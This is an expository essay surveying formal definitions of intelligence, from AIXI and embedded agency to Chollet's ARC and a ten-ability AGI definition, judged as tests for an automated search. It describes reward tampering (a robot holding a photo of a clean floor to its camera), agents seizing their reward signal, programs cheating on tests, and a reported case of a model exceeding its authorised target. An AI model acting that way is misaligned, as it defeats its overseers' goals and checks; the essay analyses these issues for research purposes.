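The reward signal causes a different problem. Suppose a cleaning robot gets its rewards from a camera that looks at the floor. Cleaning earns 0.8 per cycle. The robot can also take 10 cycles to fetch a photograph of a spotless floor, then earn 1 per cycle by holding it in front of the lens. Over 100 cycles, cleaning earns 80 and the photograph earns 90, so AIXI will use the photograph once it has learned that this works. How often real machines will have such options, and find them, is an empirical question. But the definition of intelligence is flawed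 as well as the agent, because universal intelligence adds up the rewards and gives the robot with the photograph the higher score. Replacing the rewards with a utility function over observations wouldn't prevent this, since the photograph changes the observations too.

Even when nothing threatens the machine or its rewards, the boundary makes learning harder. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) explain that the laws of physics don't single out any particular robot, so a program that predicts what a robot will see also needs a bridge rule, which picks out the robot's camera and translates the state of the universe into pixels. They suspect that this rule takes more bits to describe than the laws. The boundary also gives too much importance to events that are simple from the robot's point of view. "All pixels are black" is a short description, so a program in which physics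 changes whenever the pixels go black is only slightly longer than one with ordinary physics. An AIXI-like agent would therefore be quite unsure what happens to the world when someone covers its camera.

### Whether the simplest repair fails

The most direct fix is for the agent to model its actions the same way as its observations. It uses Solomonoff's prior for the whole sequence of actions and observations, so that one program can explain both, rather than a prior over programs that turn actions into observations. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. They say researchers usually assumed without proof that this approach would fail, and they examine that assumption mathematically.

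In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and the environment returns the same digit as a reward. A person would notice the pattern within a few rounds. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some infinite sequences of actions, the joint prior never reliably gives this pattern a high probability, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of rewards shrinks to zero. AIXI's own prior avoids this problem because one of its programs returns the action as the reward and keeps a fixed share of the weight.

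This result doesn't prove that joint AIXI fails. The theorem lets an adversary pick the troublesome sequences, which no program can generate, whereas joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never produce one. Part of the problem can also be fixed by scaling up the predictor's probabilities for the next digit, which add up to less than 1 because some programs in the prior stop producing output. Once the probabilities add up to 1, the predictor eventually learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Nobody knows whether this is also true of environments that involve chance. Both versions of joint AIXI are uncomputable, so a solver can't run either of them.

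### Letting the environment run the agent

Orseau and Ring made a more drastic change in two stages. In the first, the environment can rewrite the agent's code and memory, but a separate device of unlimited power still runs the code. In the second, which they call space-time embedding, the environment runs the code as well. The agent is then just a region of the world with certain contents. Let *π*(1) be the initial contents, which the programmers choose, and *π*(*t*) the contents at step *t*. The best agent is the *π*(1) of at most *l* bits with the highest value *V*, where

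*V*(*π*(1) … *π*(*t*−1)) = Σ<sub>*π*(*t*)</sub> *ρ*(*π*(*t*) | *π*(1) … *π*(*t*−1)) [*γ*(*t*) *u*(*π*(1) … *π*(*t*)) + *V*(*π*(1) … *π*(*t*))]

Here *ρ* stands for the laws of the universe and gives the probability of each possible next content. The utility function *u* gives the history so far a score from 0 to 1, and *γ*(*t*) is the importance of step *t*. The formula has no separate actions or observations. It doesn't need a time limit for the agent's thinking, because the universe determines how much computation happens in that region.

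Their example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a particular pattern, its "heart", and the utility is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Small moving patterns called gliders may drift in from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, which may require the agent to detect and avoid gliders. The agent has no reward signal to seize, because the utility depends directly on the heart's cells.

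In a universe this simple, the definition gives a test that a computer can run. Suppose the square is 20 cells wide, so each candidate has 400 bits, and a candidate passes if the heart is still in place after 1,000 steps. Influences travel at most one cell per step, so a grid of 2,020 by 2,020 cells is large enough. By the same calculation as for plans with uncertain effects, about 1.4 million random surroundings are enough to measure every candidate's survival rate to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence. Cook's construction could turn this test into an enormous 3-SAT formula.

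For the real world we have only the definition. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into *ρ*", the universe we live in. Someone also has to supply *u*, and Oesterheld (2016) says that models that separate the agent from its environment leave open what an embedded agent's utility function is. Wyeth and Hutter think that the definition captures all the problems of embeddedness but assumes so little that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence. I agree with them about its value as a theory, since the formula doesn't show what a good agent would be like. This matters less for a search, because a solver only needs to rank candidates.

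### Agents that can predict one another

Reflective oracles address the fact that AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, introduced them in 2015. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than *p*?", even if the program consults the same oracle. An ordinary oracle could not do this, because a program could ask whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2 and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly *p*. If it says "yes" half the time in this example, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the random answers are allowed.

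When AIXI's hypotheses include programs with access to a reflective oracle, they also include worlds containing other agents of the same kind. Wyeth and Hutter call this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. At least one reflective oracle is limit computable, so a program can approximate this version of AIXI in the limit, which is more than anyone has shown for exact AIXI. This improves the definition but still doesn't provide a test that runs within limited computing resources. The agent also still maximises a reward that it might seize.

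*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this work. Its agents form beliefs about whole universes that contain them, so they predict their own actions as well as their observations. An agent's actions are then evidence about what similar agents will do.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its choice as separate from the world will defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other player does. An agent of the new kind, playing against an exact copy of itself, expects the copy to make the same choice, so it compares 3 points with 1 and cooperates. With these payoffs, it would still cooperate with an imperfect copy if it expected their choices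 to match more than 5/7 of the time.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, while causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential answer for embedded agents. They also prove that each of their agents eventually responds nearly optimally to its own beliefs, provided that those beliefs give some weight to the true universe. To guarantee this condition for a prior that covers all computable universes, they use reflective oracles, so their ideal agent also needs unlimited computation. They call it a potential "gold standard", and it could serve as a theoretical standard for comparing programs, although it cannot be run.

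### Whether software can be intelligent without a body

Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist, objects to treating an agent as a piece of software. Software does nothing until hardware interprets it, and the same string of bits may play chess on one machine and crash another. AIXI also depends on an interpreter, its reference machine. Bennett concludes that claims about how well software performs are subjective if they leave out the hardware that runs it. He calls this separation of software from hardware computational dualism, after the doctrine that mind and body are distinct substances.

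Bennett's alternative describes the body and its surroundings as one system that passes through different states. The body fixes a finite vocabulary of facts that the system can register and act on. Among the rules that fit what the system has learned, he prefers the weakest, the one that allows the most cases, over the shortest. For example, suppose a robot can distinguish eight kinds of parcel and its makers have shown it the right bin for four of them. A rule that lists only those four allows four pairings. The rule "heavy parcels go left and light ones go right" allows eight, so it is weaker, and the robot should choose it even if its description is longer.

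Bennett proves that the weakest rule is the most likely to carry over to new tasks if every task the vocabulary can express is equally likely. I don't think this makes the measure fully objective, because weighting tasks equally is an assumption, like Legg and Hutter's preference for short programs, even though the vocabulary may be a fact about the body. The vocabulary is finite, so a computer can count the cases a rule allows, or estimate the number with a 3-SAT solver and Stockmeyer's method if each case is quick to check. The test can therefore be run on toy systems, but for a real robot someone would first have to write down its whole vocabulary.

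### Scoring outcomes instead of rewards

We can avoid both the boundary and the reward channel by looking only at what happens in the world. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed to measure how small a target an agent hits. We need a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way to count them. If an agent brings about outcome *x*, its optimisation power in bits is

−log<sub>2</sub>(number of outcomes at least as good as *x* / number of all outcomes)

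An outcome among the best 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits, since each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of the second-best outcome out of eight, which scores 2 bits.

The score depends on whether we count final states or sequences of actions. Two lamps have four possible final states, so someone who wants both on and succeeds scores 2 bits. The earlier lamp problem allows nine sequences of switch presses in two steps, and two of them turn both lamps on, so counting sequences gives a score of log<sub>2</sub>(9/2), or about 2.17 bits.

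*How to measure optimisation power* objects that the number measures how hard an outcome is to find but not how good it is, so an AI could score thousands of bits more than a person for a solution that is barely better. Readers of Yudkowsky's post added that the formula ignores the number of attempts, and one asked what distinguishes intelligence from wealth, which also lets people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which also requires using few resources and succeeding in many fields, but the formula includes neither requirement.

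For a small problem with a definite ranking, a computer can calculate the score or estimate it by sampling. Yudkowsky accepted that exact values are infeasible to calculate for most real problems. The definition also requires the ranking as an input, so someone who cannot say which outcomes are better cannot use it as a test.

To infer the ranking from an agent's behaviour, we need a way to rule out goals made up to fit whatever happened. Suppose 30 coin flips produce some irregular sequence. Whatever the sequence, we could say that a mind wanted exactly that one and achieved 30 bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky's answer was to count the bits needed to describe the goal against the bits of optimisation. Specifying the sequence takes about 30 bits, so positing the goal explains nothing. A goal is worth attributing to something only if it saves more bits in predicting events than it takes to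 describe.

### Kosoy's score for programs and their goals

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, has developed both ideas for agents that are part of the physical world. In the theory she published with Appel, a hypothesis covers the state of the universe together with the outputs of all programs, and is used to work out which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the world would look different had the program's output been different. Suppose a lamp lights up with probability 0.7 if a certain program outputs 1, and with probability 0.4 if it outputs 0. The difference is 0.3, so under the theory the universe runs the program with a probability of at least 0.3.

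An agent's losses (negative utilities) depend on which computations the universe runs and what they output. Defining losses this way replaces the reward channel and lets the agent locate itself by finding where its own code is running. With ordinary probabilities, the theory would imply that nearly all programs are always running, so Kosoy and Appel use infra-Bayesianism, which represents beliefs as sets of probability distributions and judges a policy by its worst case within the set.

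Let *L*(*π*) be the loss when the agent follows policy *π*, and let *G*<sup>∗</sup> be the policy that program *G* actually carries out. The score of *G*, in bits, is

*g*(*G*) = −log<sub>2</sub> Pr<sub>*π*∼*ξ*</sub>[*L*(*π*) ≤ *L*(*G*<sup>∗</sup>)]

The score of *G* is the probability that a policy drawn at random from a distribution *ξ* does at least as well as *G*, converted into bits. If one random policy in 1,024 does as well, the score is 10. Kosoy and Appel suggest a *ξ* that favours simple policies. They see no obvious counterpart to AIXI in this theory, because no agent can have an infinite score. However, they expect agents with arbitrarily high finite scores to exist.

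Kosoy later used the score to infer what a program is trying to achieve. With *U* for a utility function and *K*(*U*) for the length of its shortest description, the probability that *G* pursues *U* is proportional to

2<sup>−*K*(*U*)</sup> / Pr<sub>*π*∼*ξ*</sub>[*U*(*π*) ≥ *U*(*G*<sup>∗</sup>)]

which equals 2<sup>*g* − *K*(*U*)</sup>. Suppose the utility function "win at chess" takes 500 bits to describe, and a program plays so well that *g* is 560. The difference is 60 bits. A rival explanation is that the program just wants to do exactly what it does. If its behaviour takes 5,000 bits to describe, so does this utility function. But *ξ* gives that behaviour a probability of about 2<sup>−5,000</sup>, so *g* is also about 5,000 and the difference is close to zero. The chess explanation therefore gets about 2<sup>60</sup> times the weight. If *ξ* treated all action sequences equally, the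 rival explanation could win.

Readers of Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research programme, found two difficulties with the inference. One is that a very strong agent can get a low score. Shannon's exhaustive procedure plays perfect chess and might take only 100 bits more to describe than the goal of winning. A random policy is then perfect with probability at least about 2<sup>−600</sup>, so no chess program can score more than about 100 bits above the description length of its goal. Kosoy replied that she was aware of this and expects the version without resource limits to be only a toy model. A realistic version would also count computing time as part of a policy's complexity.

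The other difficulty is that behaviour may not determine the goal. If a chess program never opens with a certain move, we can set the utility of every game that begins with that move to zero, and the program's play is still the best possible. Kosoy agreed that this refuted her uniqueness conjecture as stated, and suggested ways to fix it. The altered utility function takes a few more bits to describe, so it gets less weight, but it isn't excluded.

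Kosoy and Appel's mathematics requires that an agent never prefer the universe to run fewer computations. They point out that, for an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death must then be the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never make things worse. Many people can imagine lives or worlds they consider worse than nothing, and this theory cannot express that preference. Kosoy and Appel suggest that humans may not be perfect physicalists, that the formalism may be wrong, or that we should accept the consequence. I think it is more likely that the formalism is wrong than that we should accept the consequence, because a definition of goals that excludes such an ordinary preference is too narrow for most people who would want to use it.

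Kosoy confirmed in the discussion of the 2023 overview that performance, as she defines it, is uncomputable because it involves Solomonoff's prior. Limiting the programs, policies and time could give a computable score for a toy world, but scoring a real machine would also require a written model of the world and its link to computations. About a year after publishing the physicalist theory, Kosoy reported little progress on its open problems and no new faults. In 2023 she was fairly optimistic that the programme would eventually succeed, but wrote that most of the work still lay ahead. According to a later note in the overview, there are several active lines of research and more problems ready for work than researchers to work on them.

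## Judging whether a definition of intelligence is good enough

The owner of a fast 3-SAT solver needs some way to choose between several mathematical definitions of intelligence. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced a similar choice in the mid-twentieth century, when he wanted an exact concept to replace the everyday word "probability". He thought one replacement could be more satisfactory than another, but that it made no sense to ask whether one was right or wrong, because the everyday word is too vague to settle the matter. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) judges definitions of intelligence by Carnap's four requirements: similarity to the everyday concept, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. The similarity need not be close. For example, zoologists stopped counting whales as fish because a narrower concept of fish was more useful to them.

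A search makes further demands, because a computer has to apply the definition to every candidate, including programs that nobody has ever imagined. A definition meant to guide a search should meet five criteria:

1. It is mathematically complete, so it contains no word that someone still has to interpret.
2. A computer can evaluate it for any candidate with a realistic amount of time and memory.
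3. The result does not hinge on arbitrary choices, such as the choice of a programming language.
4. It ranks known systems sensibly, for example by putting a person above a pocket calculator.
5. A candidate with a very high score would be what the person searching wanted.

A definition can rank every known system sensibly and still lead a search to something useless. Psychologists use IQ tests to compare people, and the results are fairly stable. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) point out in *Measuring universal intelligence* that relatively simple, specialised programs can cheat on such tests. Psychologists testing people never had to guard against these programs, but a search through short programs might find one early.

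### Smith's tests with checkable answers

Smith (2006), in *Mathematical definition of "intelligence" (abbreviated version)*, based a definition on NP. Each of his intelligence tests consists of two programs: a problem generator, which produces an endless series of problems, and a solution checker, which scores the answers. For each problem, the generator also produces secret data that the checker can read but the entity being tested cannot. The entity may submit any number of trial answers before it requests the next problem, but only the last one counts. If it has finished *K* problems by time *T*, its total score is the sum of its scores on those problems, *S*<sub>1</sub> + … + *S*<sub>*K*</sub>. One entity is more intelligent than another if, as *T* grows without limit, it does at least as well on every test and better on some.

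Both programs must run quickly so that a sceptic can verify the scores, which limits the questions to NP. Smith did not think this limit excluded much. An entity that could answer all NP questions could find a factor of 9,797 or a way out of a maze, but also a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in under 200 pages, if one exists. He argued that such entities would be clearly intelligent "even if they can do nothing other than this".

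The imagined 3-SAT solver is already extremely intelligent by this standard, at least on tests without secret data. That will disappoint an owner who hoped to use the solver to find an intelligent machine, because the solver does nothing until someone writes the next formula.

No entity can get the highest possible score on every test. For example, a test might require predicting *N* fresh coin tosses in round *N*, which limits the expected total score to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or 1. Smith's main theorem therefore compares entities with one another. It describes a program that, in the long run, does at least as well on every test as any competitor that runs in polynomial time, while using at most a constant factor more computing time. The program goes through all possible competitors, adding one each round. It works out how the new competitor would have scored on the past problems, then answers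 the current problem with the best competitor found so far.

The program is short, and Smith says it would not be difficult to write out in full. But the time it needs to reach a competitor with *ℓ* bits of code is proportional to 2<sup>*ℓ*</sup>. At a billion competitors per second, reaching one with 100 bits would take about 40 trillion years. In the longer version of the paper, *Mathematical definition of "intelligence" (and consequences)*, Smith calls the obvious versions of this program "useless for practical purposes". He also acknowledges that he had rediscovered much of Hutter's work.

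So it is easy to write down a program that meets Smith's definition of a top scorer but that nobody would want. The definition counts only long-run performance, so a machine that learns in a day can tie with one that takes 40 trillion years. It also leaves most known systems unranked. For example, a chess program and a route planner each beat the other on some test, so neither counts as more intelligent. The definition does have the advantage of needing no weights, because it never adds up scores from different tests.

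Smith argued that no method could do much better than 2<sup>*ℓ*</sup> in the worst case. One case of finding the best competitor is finding a cipher's secret key from examples of encrypted text, which cryptographers believe takes exponential time. A fast 3-SAT algorithm would overturn that belief. It could directly find the *ℓ*-bit program that would have scored best on the past problems, much as the learning query finds a program that fits past observations. Smith's program would then be practical for competitors of manageable length, though its owner would still have to supply the problems.

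### Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's adaptive tests

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe started from Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which adds up an agent's rewards over all computable environments, but wanted a test that someone could run in practice. It had to work for animals, people and machines at any level of ability and any speed. The examiner also had to be able to stop at any time and get an approximate score.

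They built on tests from the late 1990s, known as C-tests, with puzzles such as "a, d, g, j, …", where the answer is "m". These resemble questions from an IQ test, but the difficulty of each comes from a calculation instead of from how many people get it right. The calculation cannot use Kolmogorov complexity, which no computer can determine in general. A measure proposed by Leonid Levin avoids the problem by adding the logarithm of a program's running time *t*(*p*) to its length *ℓ*(*p*):

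*Kt*(*x*) = min<sub>*p*</sub> [*ℓ*(*p*) + log<sub>2</sub> *t*(*p*)]

The minimum is over all programs *p* that print *x*. A 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has a total of 30. If a 25-bit program prints the same sequence in 4 steps, its total is 27, so the complexity of the sequence is at most 27. A computer can find the minimum because it can stop running a program once its total is too high to beat the best one found so far. To beat a total of 27, a 20-bit program has to finish in fewer than 128 steps.

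For interactive tests, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe use a variant of this measure to choose *m* environments, let the agent act *n* times in each, and average the rewards:

score(*π*) = (1/*mn*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *r*(*i*, *j*)

Here *r*(*i*, *j*) is the reward for the agent's *i*th action in environment *j*. The environments are balanced so that an agent acting at random has an expected score of zero. In the version that an examiner can interrupt, the environments become more complex when the agent succeeds and simpler when it fails. A capable agent therefore spends most of its time in difficult environments, which contribute almost nothing to Legg and Hutter's sum.

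A computer can run this test, but someone still has to choose the machine that generates the environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe write that the test measures general intelligence if the machines are "unbiased". Nobody has a satisfactory definition of that word, for the reasons Leike and Hutter showed with their bad priors. The test's ranking of known systems is also doubtful. In 2011 a group that included Hernández-Orallo and Dowe gave a simple version of the test to people and to Q-learning, a basic learning program that estimates how much reward each action leads to. The two got similar scores. Randomly generated environments rarely contain other agents, language or the physical regularities that people are good at using.

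### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

Both of these approaches score what an agent achieves. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected that developers can buy achievement with training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In slightly simplified notation, a system's intelligence is

*I* = Avg<sub>*T*</sub> [*w*<sub>*T*</sub> *θ*<sub>*T*</sub> Σ<sub>*C*</sub> *q*<sub>*C*</sub> · *D* / (*P* + *E*)]

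The average runs over a chosen range of tasks *T*. For each task, *w*<sub>*T*</sub> is the value we place on it, *θ*<sub>*T*</sub> is the level of skill required, and *q*<sub>*C*</sub> is the probability of a course of training *C*. The other three quantities are shares of the information in the task's shortest solution. *P* (priors) is the share the system starts with, and *E* (experience) is the share it gets from training. *D* (generalisation difficulty) is the share still missing when the system's starting knowledge is combined with the shortest program that fits the training examples.

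Suppose the solution to a task takes 100 bits. System A starts with 10 of them, gets 40 from training and has to work out the other 50, so its ratio is 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1. System B starts with 50, gets 30 from training and has to work out the other 20, so its ratio is 0.2/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.25. If both reach the required skill, A counts as four times as intelligent at this task.

Chollet's definition can contradict the ones that score achievement. Vastola (2025), in a blog post also titled *What is intelligence?*, imagines an enormous book that lists the best response to every situation, and considers it obviously intelligent. An agent that followed the book would score close to the maximum on universal intelligence but zero on Chollet's formula, where *D* = 0 because the book contains every solution from the start. Carnap found that people similarly used "probability" with two different meanings,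 how strongly evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run. He did not think any broader concept could cover both. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, but accepts that this efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence.

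The formula is complete only after someone has chosen the tasks, their values, the courses of training and a reference machine. Chollet describes the values as subjective, and he deliberately chose a human-like range of tasks. *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) argues that Chollet's measure, like Legg and Hutter's, is flawed because it judges software apart from the hardware that runs it. The formula also uses Kolmogorov complexity, so no computer can evaluate it in general. Nobody can say what share of a task's solution a large language model's training has already supplied.

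Chen objects that children learn better than adults in many studies, so the definition implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up. This is a problem if the definition has to match everyday speech, but Carnap allowed definitions to differ considerably from it where that is useful. Chen also points out that learning curves can cross, as when one student quickly masters 90% of a subject and then slows down while another catches up. Chollet's formula deals with this by fixing the required skill *θ*<sub>*T*</sub>, although a different choice of *θ*<sub>*T*</sub> may then reverse the ranking. Chen further complains that the definition assumes unlimited data, but in Chollet's formula additional experience lowers the score.

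### What an ARC score measures

Nobody could calculate the formula, so Chollet built a substitute test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. The tasks assume only knowledge that is close to innate in people, such as recognising objects and counting, so that people and machines start from a similar position. But the score is the share of tasks solved, and doesn't measure *D*, *P* or *E*. Chollet listed this among ARC's weaknesses, and added that nobody had yet established whether success on ARC predicts success elsewhere.

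AI systems have since scored nearly full marks on the original version. *PotARCin* (2026) investigates whether systems that produce the right grid have learned the rule as a skill they can reuse in closely related applications, which the original test does not check.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. An agent has to explore each game, infer its rules and goals, and plan its actions, as Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. People can solve all the games, but the best AI model scored 0.50% at release. In September, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

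The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes the game's output to the model and the model's actions back to the game. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it selects. OpenAI's harness, designed for its own models, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

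OpenAI had already noticed the effect in July, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar change for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After Astra's launch, the developers of Strands Agents, an agent toolkit, claimed an even larger effect. Their *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* gives that score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in their own harness, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. This is their own figure and does not have the standing of a result from ARC Prize. These results fit Bennett's objection, because changing what stands between the software and the world can change the result as much as changing the software.

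ARC Prize defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls the model, Astra, a step change in how efficiently it learns to solve new environments. Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels, but ARC Prize declined to call it AGI.

The number of actions measures only the experience a system gains inside the games, so there is no contradiction here. Chollet's definition also counts what the system knew beforehand, and Astra's training gave it more text and code than any person could read. The test cannot subtract that knowledge. The definition also covers a range of tasks, whereas ARC-AGI-3 contains one kind of game. A search that used the ARC score as its test might therefore find a program that is excellent at such games and can do nothing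 else.

### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on human psychology instead of a theory of computation. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, it adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results.

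The score is the sum of ten parts, each worth up to 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. The tasks range from naming the aims of the Congress of Vienna to deciding whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for storing long-term memories.

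Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are a choice. If long-term memory storage counted for half of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 32%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that cannot retain new information could be generally intelligent, however high its speed score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the plain average. A geometric mean, for example, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero would reduce GPT-5's total to zero. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total.

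The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is "not an automatic evaluation nor a dataset". People grade the tasks by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues have good reasons for this, because fixed sets of questions usually fail to cover the ability they are meant to measure, and companies sometimes train models on very similar questions. They advise evaluators to rephrase questions and look for new ones. This makes the definition harder to cheat, but a 3-SAT solver cannot use it. The solver's owner could freeze one set of questions and answers and search for a program that passes, but would lose the human graders' protection against cheating.

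### Prediction and benefit

Chen compares six kinds of definition, including IQ, maximising rewards and learning efficiency, and prefers the one that equates intelligence with the ability to predict. Predictions are easy to check, and the definition applies to both people and machines. But it also counts a weather forecasting system as intelligent, and it cannot distinguish between two people who foresee rain if only one takes an umbrella. Chen therefore proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from those predictions.

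The two abilities closely match the learning and planning queries that a participant in the 2011 thread wanted to give to a 3-SAT solver. A computer can score predictions by comparing them with what happens, but to score benefits it needs a description of what counts as a benefit, just as the planning query needs a description of the desired outcome *A*. Chen's definition can therefore guide a search only after someone has written the objective.

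### How the definitions compare

The table applies the five criteria to these definitions and to Kosoy's measure, which scores a program by how rarely a random policy would do as well.

| Definition | Mathematically complete? | Can a computer evaluate it? | Free of arbitrary choices? | Ranks known systems sensibly? | Would a top scorer be what was wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Yes, for a given reference machine | Only with limits on programs and time | No, rankings depend on the machine | Yes, for a handful of simple learning programs | Doubtful, since it may seize control of its rewards |
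| Smith's ranking | Yes | One test for a limited time, but not the whole ranking | Mostly, since it needs no weights | Leaves most pairs unranked | No, a hopelessly slow program qualifies |
| Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's tests | Yes, for a given reference machine and class of environments | Yes | No, the machine and the class matter | Doubtful, since people and Q-learning got similar scores | Only if the sampled environments resemble the intended ones |
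| Chollet's efficiency | Yes, once someone chooses tasks, values, training and a machine | No, so researchers use ARC instead | No, and deliberately human-centred | Unknown, since nobody can calculate it for real systems | A fast learner, but with no particular goal |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | No, graders interpret the tasks | No | No, the weights are a choice | Yes, for GPT-4 and GPT-5 | Probably, if the graders notice attempts to cheat |
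| Kosoy's measure | Yes, within an unfinished theory | No | No, it depends on the prior and on how one draws random policies | Unknown | Depends on the goal that someone supplies |

None of the six definitions meets all the criteria. The definitions that a computer can evaluate, at least in a limited form, use environments or problems that someone has to choose, and a search will find whatever does well on those. The definition of Hendrycks and colleagues is closest to what most people mean by intelligence, but it relies on human judgement to stay close to that meaning.

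### Whether "intelligence" is a technical term

Adams would not find these results surprising. He thinks no solid concept in mathematics or computer science corresponds to intelligence, so nobody can prove theorems about it, calculate its limits or test for its presence. In his view, people stop calling an ability intelligence as soon as they can measure it. Computational hardness is a technical term, and results about it hold for any solver, however clever. He would like debates about AI safety to use it, and suggests using hard problems to confine dangerous AIs, as cryptographers use them to stop attackers from reading encrypted messages.

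Changing from one standard model of a computer to another does not move a problem into or out of P, because each model can simulate the other with only a polynomial slowdown. But changing the reference machine can reverse a ranking by universal intelligence, so people who define intelligence have to consider the choice of machine, which complexity theorists can ignore.

Taken literally, Adams's claim is false. Leike and Hutter proved theorems about universal intelligence, including limits on what we can learn from it, and Smith proved theorems about his own definition. These definitions are as exact as the definition of NP, though someone may consider them inadequate.

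Hardness also cannot be used to compare agents, which is what people want a concept of intelligence for. It is a property of problems, so it limits a chess champion and a beginner in the same way and does not show which of them will win. If people are far below the limits that hardness sets, a machine could be far above people without violating any theorem. A fast 3-SAT algorithm would make every NP-complete problem easy, including those Adams would use to confine an AI, but it would not give its owner a definition of intelligence.

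Many claims about the dangers of AI don't need such a definition. For example, OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond their authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own products, but the question has a definite answer whether or not either model is intelligent. Adams's criticism is more damaging to arguments that infer what a machine could do merely from calling it "superintelligent".

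### Whether anyone needs a definition

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who helped invent the diffusion models behind many image generators, accepts that nobody can define intelligence precisely but does not think this matters. Vastola reports that he made the argument in a talk by comparing AI to early aircraft. Between 1903 and 1905, the Wright brothers went from flying hundreds of feet to flying tens of miles without defining flight. Their machines could not turn like a bird or stay up as long, and people could argue about whether this was really flying, but the argument made no difference to the aircraft. Similarly, people can see that AI models are improving, and developers have improved them through training, without a definition of intelligence.

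Vastola finds this reasonable but still wants a working definition, because it helps separate questions that researchers can answer from purely philosophical ones. Searching for a machine also differs from building one. The Wrights had no definition of flight, but they tested the lift of model wings in a wind tunnel and later measured the distance and duration of their flights. These tests were enough because the Wrights designed each machine themselves and already knew roughly what they wanted. An automatic search for the machine that stays in the air longest might have returned a balloon, and a search for the one that covers a mile fastest might have returned an artillery shell.

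Bennett suggests a way to search without a finished definition. When a problem lacks clear rules and goals, a computer can search for criteria that explain a set of observed examples. For instance, someone could collect machines that people accept as flying and machines they don't, then look for a short rule that separates the two groups. But the rule would be reliable only for machines like those in the collection. If the collection contained no balloons, a search for a flying machine that used the rule might still produce a balloon.

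The Wright brothers' example therefore shows that people can make progress without a definition as long as they inspect the results and change their tests when something goes wrong. It does not help someone who must write the test once and accept whatever a powerful solver returns.

### In what sense formal models of intelligence exist

Universal intelligence, Smith's ranking and Chollet's formula are formal models of intelligence in the same sense that the Turing machine is a formal model of computation, and Smith compares his definition to Turing's. So the objector in the 2011 thread was wrong to say that nobody has a rigorous notion of intelligence, if "rigorous" means mathematically exact.

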